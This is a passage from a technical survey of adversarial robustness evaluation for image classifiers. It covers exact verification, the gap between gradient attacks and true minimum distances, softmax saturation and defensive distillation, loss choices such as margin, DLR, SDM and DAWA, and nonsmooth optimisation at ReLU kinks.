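The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a single linear program, but a loose one that allows outputs the real network can't produce. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, a ReLU whose input is 0 could output anything up to 1.2. The lowest margin in the loose problem is never higher than the true one, so if it is positive, no adversarial example exists. Otherwise the solver can split the problem into two tighter ones, with one switch set to 0 in the first and to 1 in the second. It repeats this until it finds an adversarial example or rules one out in every case.

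Many ReLUs need no switch because their input keeps the same sign throughout the ball. To find them, Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick, rough bounds on each ReLU's input, then compute slower, tighter bounds only where the rough ones don't settle the sign. On one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, an average of only 312 ReLUs per image needed a switch.

### Errors in the distance

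In "Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples", Carlini and colleagues measured how far Carlini and Wagner's attack falls short of the true worst case. The attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty on the logits. They ran it on an MNIST classifier with about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, using 10 test images and targeting all 9 wrong labels for each. They then used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to search for closer adversarial examples until the range containing the minimum distance was less than 0.001 wide.

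Under the ℓ∞ norm, the proven minimum distance was on average 11.6% smaller than the distance the attack found, both on the first network and on a second one trained on PGD examples. Under the ℓ1 norm, the gap on the second network was 6.3%. The paper doesn't give the attack's number of steps or restarts, so too few of either may explain part of the gap.

The averages cover only the runs that Reluplex finished. Under ℓ∞, it finished 81 of 90 runs for the adversarially trained network but only 38 of 90 for the ordinary one. The attack's average distance on those 38 was 0.042, compared with 0.063 over all 90, so the finished runs were not typical.

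In many cases the attack missed by much more than the average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For a picture of a 9, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, towards a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the nearest example if they started with a small step towards it. Small random steps made little difference, and a real attacker doesn't know the right direction.

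Carlini and colleagues read their results as support for the conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD. The support is indirect because they compared an attack with the true minimum, not with other first-order attacks.

Comparisons between models can be more accurate than the distances they are based on. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so the errors almost cancelled in the ratio. The increase in true distance also proves that adversarial training made this network more robust on average, rather than merely hiding its gradients.

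Marro and Lombardi repeated the measurement on a larger scale, with about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, with networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example found by any of seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under ℓ∞, the distance to this example exceeded the true minimum by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

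A version of the pool that used less computation did about as well, with errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. It took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours. These errors are smaller than the 12% of Carlini and colleagues, probably in part because any wrong label counted, so an attack that did badly on one target could succeed on another. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver didn't prove an optimum, and attacks may do worse on those.

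The pool's errors were small and consistent. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. An evaluator could therefore correct much of the overestimate, but only for networks similar to those used to fit the line.

### Errors in robust accuracy

A small error in distance can cause a large error in robust accuracy. An attack that overestimates every distance by 4% fails on all images whose true distance lies between 0.96ε and ε, so the error in robust accuracy depends on how many images fall in that range.

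Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on the whole MNIST test set. The table shows four convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs each. Each was trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss within an ℓ∞ budget. The budget differs between networks, and Tjeng and colleagues tested each network at its own. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but an adversarial example exists within the budget.

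| Budget ε | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, but it missed one in nine of the vulnerable images. At 0.4, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%.

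This version of PGD was probably weak. Tjeng and colleagues don't say how many steps it used, and their analysis of the misses uses a single random start. More restarts would probably have found some of the examples it missed, as they did on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

PGD's errors also exaggerated the gap between two models. At a budget of 0.3, a larger network was 3.0 points ahead of the one in the table when measured with PGD, but only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead in the exact results.

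PGD almost always succeeded when the smallest successful perturbation was much smaller than the budget ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that perturbation approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the drop to PGD's starting points. A run succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is barely within the budget, such examples fill only a small part of the ε-ball, so fewer starting points are likely to lead to one.

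The one-pixel example shows the same pattern. Its nearest adversarial example is at δ = 0.77. About 19% of random starts lead to a misclassification with a budget of 0.8, and 25% do with a budget of 1. With a budget of 1.3, every start succeeds because moving the pixel in the opposite direction now also changes the answer.

Closeness to the budget only partly explains PGD's failures, because among images with equally distant adversarial examples, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit PGD's weakness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just under ε, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

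### Verification results from 2025 and 2026

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared PGD's results with the optima found by mixed-integer programming on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and 57% accuracy. The margin PGD reached was on average 0.17 above the lowest possible margin with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and 0.20 above it with a budget of 0.03.

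Their own search method had gaps of 0.0005 and 0.003. It writes each ReLU's input as p − q and its output as p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero. Because at least one of them must be zero, the encoding is exact without a binary variable. A standard solver for smooth problems then looks for a local optimum. Any solution that satisfies the constraints exactly gives a real input and its true margin, so it can be used as an attack.

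The comparison was uneven because PGD took only 0.002 seconds per image, while Li and colleagues' method took up to 30 seconds in the easier cases, or up to 15,000 times as long. They don't give PGD's number of steps or restarts. They also counted PGD as giving a result only when it found a misclassification, which happened for 42 images at the larger budget and 21 at the smaller, although every PGD run ends at an input whose margin is an upper limit on the true minimum. Many of the mixed-integer runs hit a 2,500-second limit, so some reference values may not be proven optima.

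The new method is also a local search with no guarantee of finding the global optimum, yet its gaps are small. This suggests that PGD fell short on this network mainly because it was a quick and simple search, not because the problem was too hard to solve in practice.

For larger networks, researchers can often only find upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. An attack gives the upper bound, and the lower bound comes from an incomplete verifier, which proves some inputs robust and leaves the rest undecided. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both bounds for 200 images per network, under ℓ2 budgets.

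| Network | Budget ε | Upper bound from PGD | Best proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected, MNIST | 1.0 | 54% | 53% |
| Convolutional, about 65,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% |

On the small network, PGD overestimates robust accuracy by at most one point. On the large one, the overestimate could be anywhere from zero to nine points, because the verifier may fail to prove some robust images robust. The verifier that proved 53% of the images robust took 0.3 hours per image, and a much faster one proved only 32.5% of the same images robust. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their networks to limit how quickly the outputs can change, because the lower bounds would otherwise be uninformative.

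Combining verifiers can narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), a quick verifier certified 14% of the inputs and a slower one 22%. Running the slower one only on inputs that the quick one couldn't certify raised the total to 36%. The upper bound was 48%, so 12% of the inputs remained undecided.

Researchers can also build networks on which gradient attacks fail by design. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted adversarial examples. The networks were trained to be wrong at chosen points and robustly correct at most others, so that standard attacks don't find the planted examples. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since any proof of robustness for an input with a planted example must be wrong. The networks include convolutional and transformer models, and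 some use smooth activations, so hidden adversarial examples don't depend on ReLU kinks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a version that includes a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers.

### How large a network exact methods can handle

The number of neurons does not reliably predict whether an exact method will finish. Tjeng and colleagues analysed a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at a budget of 8/255, and their solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But that network was trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of unaltered images. The mixed-integer solver in *E-Globe* often failed to finish within 2,500 seconds on an ordinary network with 512 ReLUs.

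The verifier's running time depends more on how many ReLUs can switch within the budget and how many wrong labels it can rule out early. At a budget of 0.1, the MNIST network in the first row of the table above had 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had 546 and took 136 seconds. In the *E-Globe* experiments, mixed-integer solving became about a hundred times slower than the local search once more than about 120 ReLUs were undecided.

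Today's leading verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each case quickly on graphics processors. The 2025 competition gave them image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds per image. It also included VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, with changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. A tool that runs out of time scores zero, so a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any verifier solved it.

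One of the competition's tests focuses on inputs that attacks leave undecided. It uses two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each and a budget of 1/255. Its designers removed images that a simple verifier could prove robust, and images on which PGD found an adversarial example with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. That attack takes up to 100,000 gradient steps per image and is far stronger than those in the comparisons above. If a verifier finds an adversarial example for one of the remaining images, the PGD search probably missed it.

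For large networks without defences, the lack of exact results matters little, because PGD already succeeds on almost every image, and each success proves that the network is not robust on that image. The lack is serious for large, adversarially trained networks, where every known attack fails on many images and exact methods can't yet determine how many of those images are robust. Results on small networks suggest that attacks could overestimate robust accuracy by less than one percentage point or by close to ten, depending on how strong the attack is and how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the perturbation budget.

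## Saturated losses and attacks that maximise the wrong quantity

An attack can search thoroughly and still fail because of the function it maximises. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual choice, can become too small for a computer to represent, and the input that maximises cross-entropy within the budget can be one that the model still classifies correctly.

### How the gradient rounds to zero

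Another way to write the input gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = the sum over all i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y).

The weights pᵢ add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the true class's probability approaches one. With two classes and a margin of m, 1 − p_y equals 1/(1 + exp(m)), which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit added to m once m is large.

PGD uses only the gradient's signs or its direction, so a small gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Above a margin of about 17, the computed p_y is exactly 1, so the true class's part of the gradient, −(1 − p_y)∇z_y, becomes zero. At a margin somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats extremely small numbers, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, which makes the whole gradient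 zero.

The table shows what happens to the "day" and "night" classifier at the picture (0.6, 0.5) if someone multiplies both logits by a constant.

| Constant | Margin | 1 − p_y | Exact gradient | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.198 | (−0.79, −0.59) | The same |
| 10 | 14 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | (−3.3, −2.5) × 10⁻⁵ | Almost the same |
| 50 | 70 | 4.0 × 10⁻³¹ | (−8.0, −6.0) × 10⁻²⁹ | (−4.0, −2.0) × 10⁻²⁹ |
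| 100 | 140 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | (−6.3, −4.7) × 10⁻⁵⁹ | (0, 0) |

With a constant of 50, the computed signs are still right, but only because darkening either pixel both lowers "day" and raises "night". If brightening a pixel raised both logits but raised "day" faster, the attacker should darken it, yet the computed gradient would point towards brightening. With a constant of 100, every entry of the computed gradient is zero, so PGD's steps leave the image unchanged.

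Multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change which one is largest, so the four classifiers in the table make the same decision on every picture. They have the same adversarial examples at the same distances, and differ only in whether a gradient attack can find them.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the first well-known defence to look strong because of this effect. The defender trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature. The defender then uses this network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, also at temperature T, and deploys the second network at temperature 1.

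Because training divides the logits by T, the distilled network learns logits about T times larger than usual. At temperature 1 these enter the softmax undivided and saturate it. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. In the original evaluation on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which is consistent with saturation.

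Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between logits, before the softmax. It found an adversarial example for every image tested on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, whether the change was measured by the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or the number of changed pixels. The attack set no limit on the size of the change, so the distances are more informative than the success rate. For randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.33 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the distilled one. Distillation may have moved adversarial examples somewhat further away, but by much less than a success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

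A simpler repair was to divide the logits by T before the softmax. This restored the gradients, and the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues worked again. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Saturation also weakens attacks on ordinary networks when the gradient is small but not zero. On undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner found an average cross-entropy gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. An attack that weighs the loss against the perturbation's size therefore needs such a large weight on the loss to start moving that the size has little effect once the gradient grows. With cross-entropy, the adversarial examples on MNIST lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 when the loss was the difference between logits. With the same difference between probabilities,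 the attack succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how it kept pixels in their valid range, while the logit version always succeeded.

An attack that uses logits can still fail if it combines them badly. JSMA, an older attack that picks pixels two at a time, rejects a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15. That class's logit may still be far too low to matter. Distillation magnified such irrelevant differences a hundredfold, so JSMA failed too, even though its gradients had not vanished.

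### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy each time. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits, with no other change, gave a much lower robust accuracy. On the full test set, the model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this accuracy to 79.7%, and Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble lowered it to 40.2%.

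An evaluator who doesn't know the right divisor can choose a loss that avoids the softmax. The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

margin loss = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) − z_y.

The margin loss is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of those two logits, without the factor of 1 − p_y found in the cross-entropy gradient. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same amount, so an extreme enough constant could still push the gradient outside the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

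The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence on scale. Write z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. Then

DLR = ((max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the first class is correct, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a DLR loss of −2/4 = −0.5, and so do logits of 500, 300 and 100. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model's answer is correct. Croce and Hein compared DLR with the margin loss on each of their 43 models. The margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

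Both losses can still lead an attack to the wrong class. In the earlier example, the true class has a logit of 0, class A has −1 + δ₁ + δ₂ and class B has −3 + 5δ₁ − 5δ₂, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Class A is the runner-up at the start, so an attack on the margin loss raises both pixels and ends at the corner where the model is still correct. A full-size sign step on DLR lowers the first pixel and raises the second. This leaves the margin at 1 but lowers class B's logit from −3 to −7, so DLR's denominator grows and the loss rises from −0.33 to −0.14 without bringing the model closer to an error.

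Attacking class B directly would have worked in one step. This is why Croce and Hein's ensemble runs DLR against nine target classes in turn. In 35 of 36 cases, across models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version with five restarts, by up to 12.5 percentage points. The targeted version used nine runs per image instead of five, but the extra runs alone are unlikely to explain the largest gaps.

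Another fix keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits automatically. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) multiply the logits by t and divide them by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when they compute the gradient. They choose t to maximise the leading term of the gradient. With two classes and a correctly classified input, this means maximising t/(1 + exp(t)), which gives t ≈ 1.28. The rescaled margin is then 1.28, however large the original was.

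On the model that Croce and Hein had rescaled, 100 steps of PGD gave these results:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.1% |
| DLR, untargeted | 45.1% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 40.1% |
| Margin loss | 40.1% |

Yu and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Rescaled cross-entropy beat the plain version on all of them and came within 0.4 points of the four-attack ensemble on 14. On the remaining model it was 7.3 points weaker than the ensemble, so other attacks are still needed.

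They attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the model in the table, where plain cross-entropy missed 39 points. On the other 14 models, plain cross-entropy was only 0.6 to 3.2 points behind, and rounding is probably not the main reason. Rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. If the top two logits differ by 0.2, rescaling increases all logits several-fold, which concentrates the weight on the leading wrong class and makes cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss.

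### Saturation without a defence

Ordinary training can also saturate a network. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its logits by a constant greater than one lowers the training loss further, so training on an easy task tends to keep enlarging the logits.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found zero gradients in some classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a scanned ballot. They trained six kinds of model without any defence and attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. For a 20-layer residual network trained on clearly marked and blank bubbles, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all the marked bubbles but none of the blank ones. A linear model had no zero gradients.

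One image of a mark gave the residual network logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it rounded to zero, and so did the gradient. A similar-looking image gave logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. Random starts didn't reliably solve the problem, because zero gradients were common enough to recur after the first step.

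DLR needs a third logit, which a two-class model doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the margin loss. The table compares the margin loss with cross-entropy, using APGD for both. "Clear" models trained only on clearly marked and blank bubbles, while "mixed" models also trained on artificial borderline marks.

| Model | Loss | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | At 64/255 | At 255/255 |
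|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Residual network, mixed | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network, mixed | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Any higher figure proves the attack failed. The second model's robust accuracy, as measured with cross-entropy, also rises with the budget, which true robust accuracy cannot do.

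With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a positive multiple of the margin loss's gradient, and one loss rises exactly when the other does. In exact arithmetic, APGD would therefore take the same steps with either loss from the same starting point. Only the loss changed in this comparison, so the large gaps in the table must come almost entirely from rounding.

### High loss with a correct answer

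With three or more classes, cross-entropy can fail as an attack objective even in exact arithmetic. If a model with K classes is correct, p_y is the largest of K probabilities, so it is at least 1/K and the loss is at most log K. If the model is wrong, p_y is at most ½ and the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. With ten classes, a model whose loss is between 0.69 and 2.30 may therefore be right or wrong, and with 1,000 classes the upper limit is 6.9.

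An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore move the input away from a misclassification. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by any δ between −1 and 1. The true class has a logit of 0, class A has a logit of −0.1 − 0.3δ, and class B has a logit of −1.1 + δ.

| δ | Probability of the true class | Class A | Class B | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.81 | Correct |
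| 1 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.95 | Correct |
| −1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Class A |

From the centre, the cross-entropy gradient points towards δ = 1, because class B's logit changes much faster than class A's. The loss within the budget is also highest at δ = 1, so a perfect optimiser would return a correctly classified input. The margin loss compares the true class only with class A, the runner-up, so its gradient leads to δ = −1, where the model is wrong. Restarts would help cross-entropy here only if the evaluator checks the model's prediction for every run, instead of keeping only the run with the highest loss.

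Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call such points high-loss non-adversarial examples. One perturbed version of a CIFAR-10 image had a loss of 1.20 but was still classified correctly, with a probability of 30% for the true class and 20% for the runner-up. Another version within the same budget had a lower loss, 1.06, but was misclassified, with 35% for the true class and 57% for a wrong one. Probabilities like these give a gradient of normal size, so no saturation is involved.

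By one estimate, this happens on 1.5% to 3% of images. On one adversarially trained network, the margin-based attack of Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 190 images where PGD with cross-entropy failed, and PGD's failures had a loss 0.105 higher on average than the successful examples. The margin-based attack also misses some images that PGD can attack successfully. On another network, only the margin-based attack succeeded on 1.57% of images, and only PGD succeeded on 1.84%.

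Sequential difference maximisation (SDM) is an attack that aims to maximise the gap between the highest wrong-class probability and the true class's probability, p_y. Maximising this gap directly tends to end at a poor local maximum, so SDM works in stages. It first lowers p_y. Later stages widen the gap while also lowering the probabilities of lower-ranked classes one at a time, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong class. A 100-step run consists of two cycles, each with five stages of ten steps.

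Liu and colleagues tested SDM on two architectures and three datasets, with four kinds of adversarial training each. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its average success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 points higher than APGD's, depending on the architecture and dataset. Much of this improvement comes from abandoning cross-entropy, which their version of APGD apparently maximised, since SDM beat the margin-based attack by only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

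The comparison also slightly favours SDM, because Liu and colleagues chose how to divide it into stages partly using the same defended models. SDM's advantage disappears at large budgets, and on CIFAR-10 APGD succeeded slightly more often at 16/255 and above.

SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points lower than the four-attack ensemble's, but it used only 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM in the ensemble raised the ensemble's success rate by 0.41 points. For these models, then, SDM mostly reduces the computation needed for a good evaluation, and it finds few errors that the ensemble would miss.

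SDM also doesn't solve the saturation problem, because it works with probabilities. In its opening stage, it follows the gradient of −p_y, which equals p_y∇L. This gradient has the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient and vanishes with it. On a distilled network or a saturated ballot classifier, SDM would probably need the logits rescaled first.

An objective can also be wrong because the model turns its logits into an answer in an unusual way. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that add a "dummy" class for every real one, so a ten-class model has 20 logits. If the dummy class paired with "cat" has the largest logit, the model outputs "cat". Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards that dummy class. A standard attack lowers the logit for "cat" until another logit exceeds it, but that other logit usually belongs to the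 dummy class, so the model still outputs "cat".

Write y′ for the dummy class paired with the true class y. A real success requires some logit other than z_y and z_y′ to exceed both of them. DAWA adds two cross-entropy losses, one for y and one for y′, after dividing the logits by the gap between the top two. The weight on the loss for y is

1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_y′))),

and the loss for y′ gets the rest, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two logits is larger. The constant c controls how sharply the weight shifts between them.

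The table gives results for one such defence on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 100 | 73.0% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 62.7% |
| Four-attack ensemble | 4,900 | 58.6% |
| DAWA | 100 | 32.0% |
| DAWA with target classes | 1,000 | 29.5% |

On two other defences of this kind, the longer version of DAWA lowered the ensemble's figures from 50.2% to 39.8% and from 57.2% to 31.3%. The ensemble's gradient-free attack also missed these errors, so better gradients alone would not have been enough to find them. The margin loss did worst, probably because the runner-up class it targets is so often the dummy class.

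DAWA worked best on this defence when c was about 2. With c at 100, the attack in effect lowers only the larger of z_y and z_y′ at each step. This matches the condition for success more closely, but the attack was weaker, perhaps because the search can then alternate between the two logits, lowering one while the other rises.

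## Kinks and jumps in the loss

A gradient describes a function only near the point where an attacker computes it. If the loss has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly, the gradient may be accurate only over a distance much smaller than the budget. If it has jumps, where the loss itself changes abruptly, the gradient may give no information about nearby losses.

Every ReLU network has kinks, because its logits are linear only while the same ReLUs stay on. The input gradient reflects only the current linear piece.

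### Stepping across a ridge

The loss L = x₂ − 10|x₁| has a sharp ridge along the line x₁ = 0 and rises slowly along that ridge as x₂ grows. An attacker starts beside the ridge at (0.01, 0), where the loss is −0.1, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

The gradient there is (−10, 1), which points almost straight at the ridge. A full gradient step crosses the ridge and ends at about (−0.0895, 0.00995), where the loss is −0.885. The best move ends on the ridge at (0, 0.0995), where the loss is 0.0995.

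Shorter steps reach the same place, but slowly. With steps of 0.01, the search zigzags across the ridge and climbs only about 0.001 along it per step, so it needs about 100 steps. Zigzagging slows the search less under an ℓ∞ budget, because a sign step moves both inputs equally far. Each step of 0.01 then climbs 0.01 along the ridge while x₁ zigzags.

A line search, which picks each step's length by testing the loss, can make the problem worse. *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (Asl and Overton, 2017) studies this function with its sign reversed, as a minimisation problem. The method accepts a step only if it achieves at least a fraction c of the improvement predicted from the gradient and the slope along the step has flattened enough. On this function, the slope condition forces every step to cross the kink. If the kink is sharp enough for the chosen c, the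 steps shrink so quickly that the search converges to a point on the ridge, even though the loss along the ridge has no upper limit. For the example above with c = 0.1, the paper's inequality limits the total climb to 0.011, however many steps the search takes.

### The steepest direction at a kink

No gradient exists exactly on a kink, so subgradients take its place. Boyd, in *Subgradients*, a set of lecture slides, defines a subgradient of L at x as any vector g for which

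L(x + δ) ≥ L(x) + g·δ for every δ.

If L is convex, its rate of increase in a direction δ is the largest g·δ over all subgradients g, as Boyd also notes. If L is concave, the inequality that defines subgradients is reversed, and the vectors that satisfy it are called supergradients. The rate of increase is then the smallest g·δ over all supergradients g, which follows from a result in Border's *Subgradients and Directional Derivatives* (2019).

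A convex kink is the bottom of a valley. For L = x₂ + 10|x₁|, the subgradients at the origin are all vectors (s, 1) with s between −10 and 10. The directions of steepest ascent under the ℓ2 norm are those of the longest subgradients, (10, 1) and (−10, 1), along which the loss rises by about 10.05 per unit of distance. Following any other non-zero subgradient g also raises the loss, by at least t‖g‖² for a step of tg with t > 0.

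The ridge in the first example is a concave kink. Its supergradients at the origin are the same vectors, but steepest ascent now follows the shortest one, (0, 1), and raises the loss at a rate of 1. Following a different supergradient can lower the loss. For example, a step of t times (10, 1) changes it by −99t. If the perturbation is measured in another norm, the dual norm determines which vector is longest or shortest.

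Losses that are neither convex nor concave need a broader definition. The Clarke subdifferential at x consists of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at points approaching x. On the ridge, those limits are (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and their weighted averages form the same set as before.

A search rarely lands exactly on a kink. Just beside one, the loss has an ordinary gradient, but *A Gradient Sampling method based on Ideal direction* (2019) notes that this gradient is a poor search direction. Gradient sampling instead computes gradients at several random points nearby and follows their shortest weighted average. Beside the ridge, averaging (−10, 1) and (10, 1) with equal weights gives (0, 1), which points along the ridge. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018) reviews the method as an extension of steepest descent. Asl and Overton caution that each iteration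 takes much more computation than an ordinary gradient step when there are many inputs.

### What theory guarantees on kinked losses

Methods with a guaranteed speed also combine nearby gradients. Kornowski describes them as two nested loops. The inner loop combines on the order of 1/τ² gradients to find a direction of ascent, and the outer loop moves a distance r in that direction, which raises the loss by an amount of order rτ. If the loss has an upper limit, the total is about 1/(rτ³) gradients, as given earlier. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 gradients when r and τ are both 0.1, compared with 100 for a smooth loss.

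These methods depend on random choices. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (Ding and Yuan, 2026) proves that a deterministic method confined to a ball or a box may need a number of queries exponential in the dimension to reach the same goal. The usual ℓ2 budget is a ball and the usual ℓ∞ budget is a box, and PGD started from the centre is deterministic.

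Even a method that reaches this goal may end well below the highest loss nearby. On a smooth function, T gradient steps lead to a point whose loss is within order r/√T of the best value within a small distance r. Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024), in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that no such guarantee is possible for functions with kinks. For every method that uses only local information, randomized or not, they construct a function with slopes of at most 1. Very probably, at every point the method visits on this function and for every r up to 1, some point within distance r has a loss at least r/100 higher.

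The chance that the method avoids this failure is at most 2T exp(−d/36). This bound stays small until T approaches a billion for an MNIST image, and 10³⁶ for a CIFAR-10 image. Every nearly flat point of these functions is a global optimum, so low local maxima do not cause the failure.

Functions built for a proof may not resemble any trained network. PGD succeeds on almost every image against an undefended ReLU network, so ordinary kinks probably slow attacks more often than they stop them, and jumps have misled evaluators far more than kinks have.

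### Defences that introduce jumps

Rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose derivative is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. Backpropagation through a rounding operation therefore returns a gradient of zero. JPEG compression has the same effect because it rounds the numbers that describe each block of the image.

Some models use rounding for reasons other than defence. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models whose weights and internal values are stored in only 8 or 4 bits so that the models fit on small devices. The output is still differentiable with respect to the input if only the weights are rounded, but not if the internal values are. Huang and colleagues warn that the resulting resistance to gradient attacks is illusory, because an attacker can compute the perturbation on the full-precision model and transfer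 it to the rounded one.

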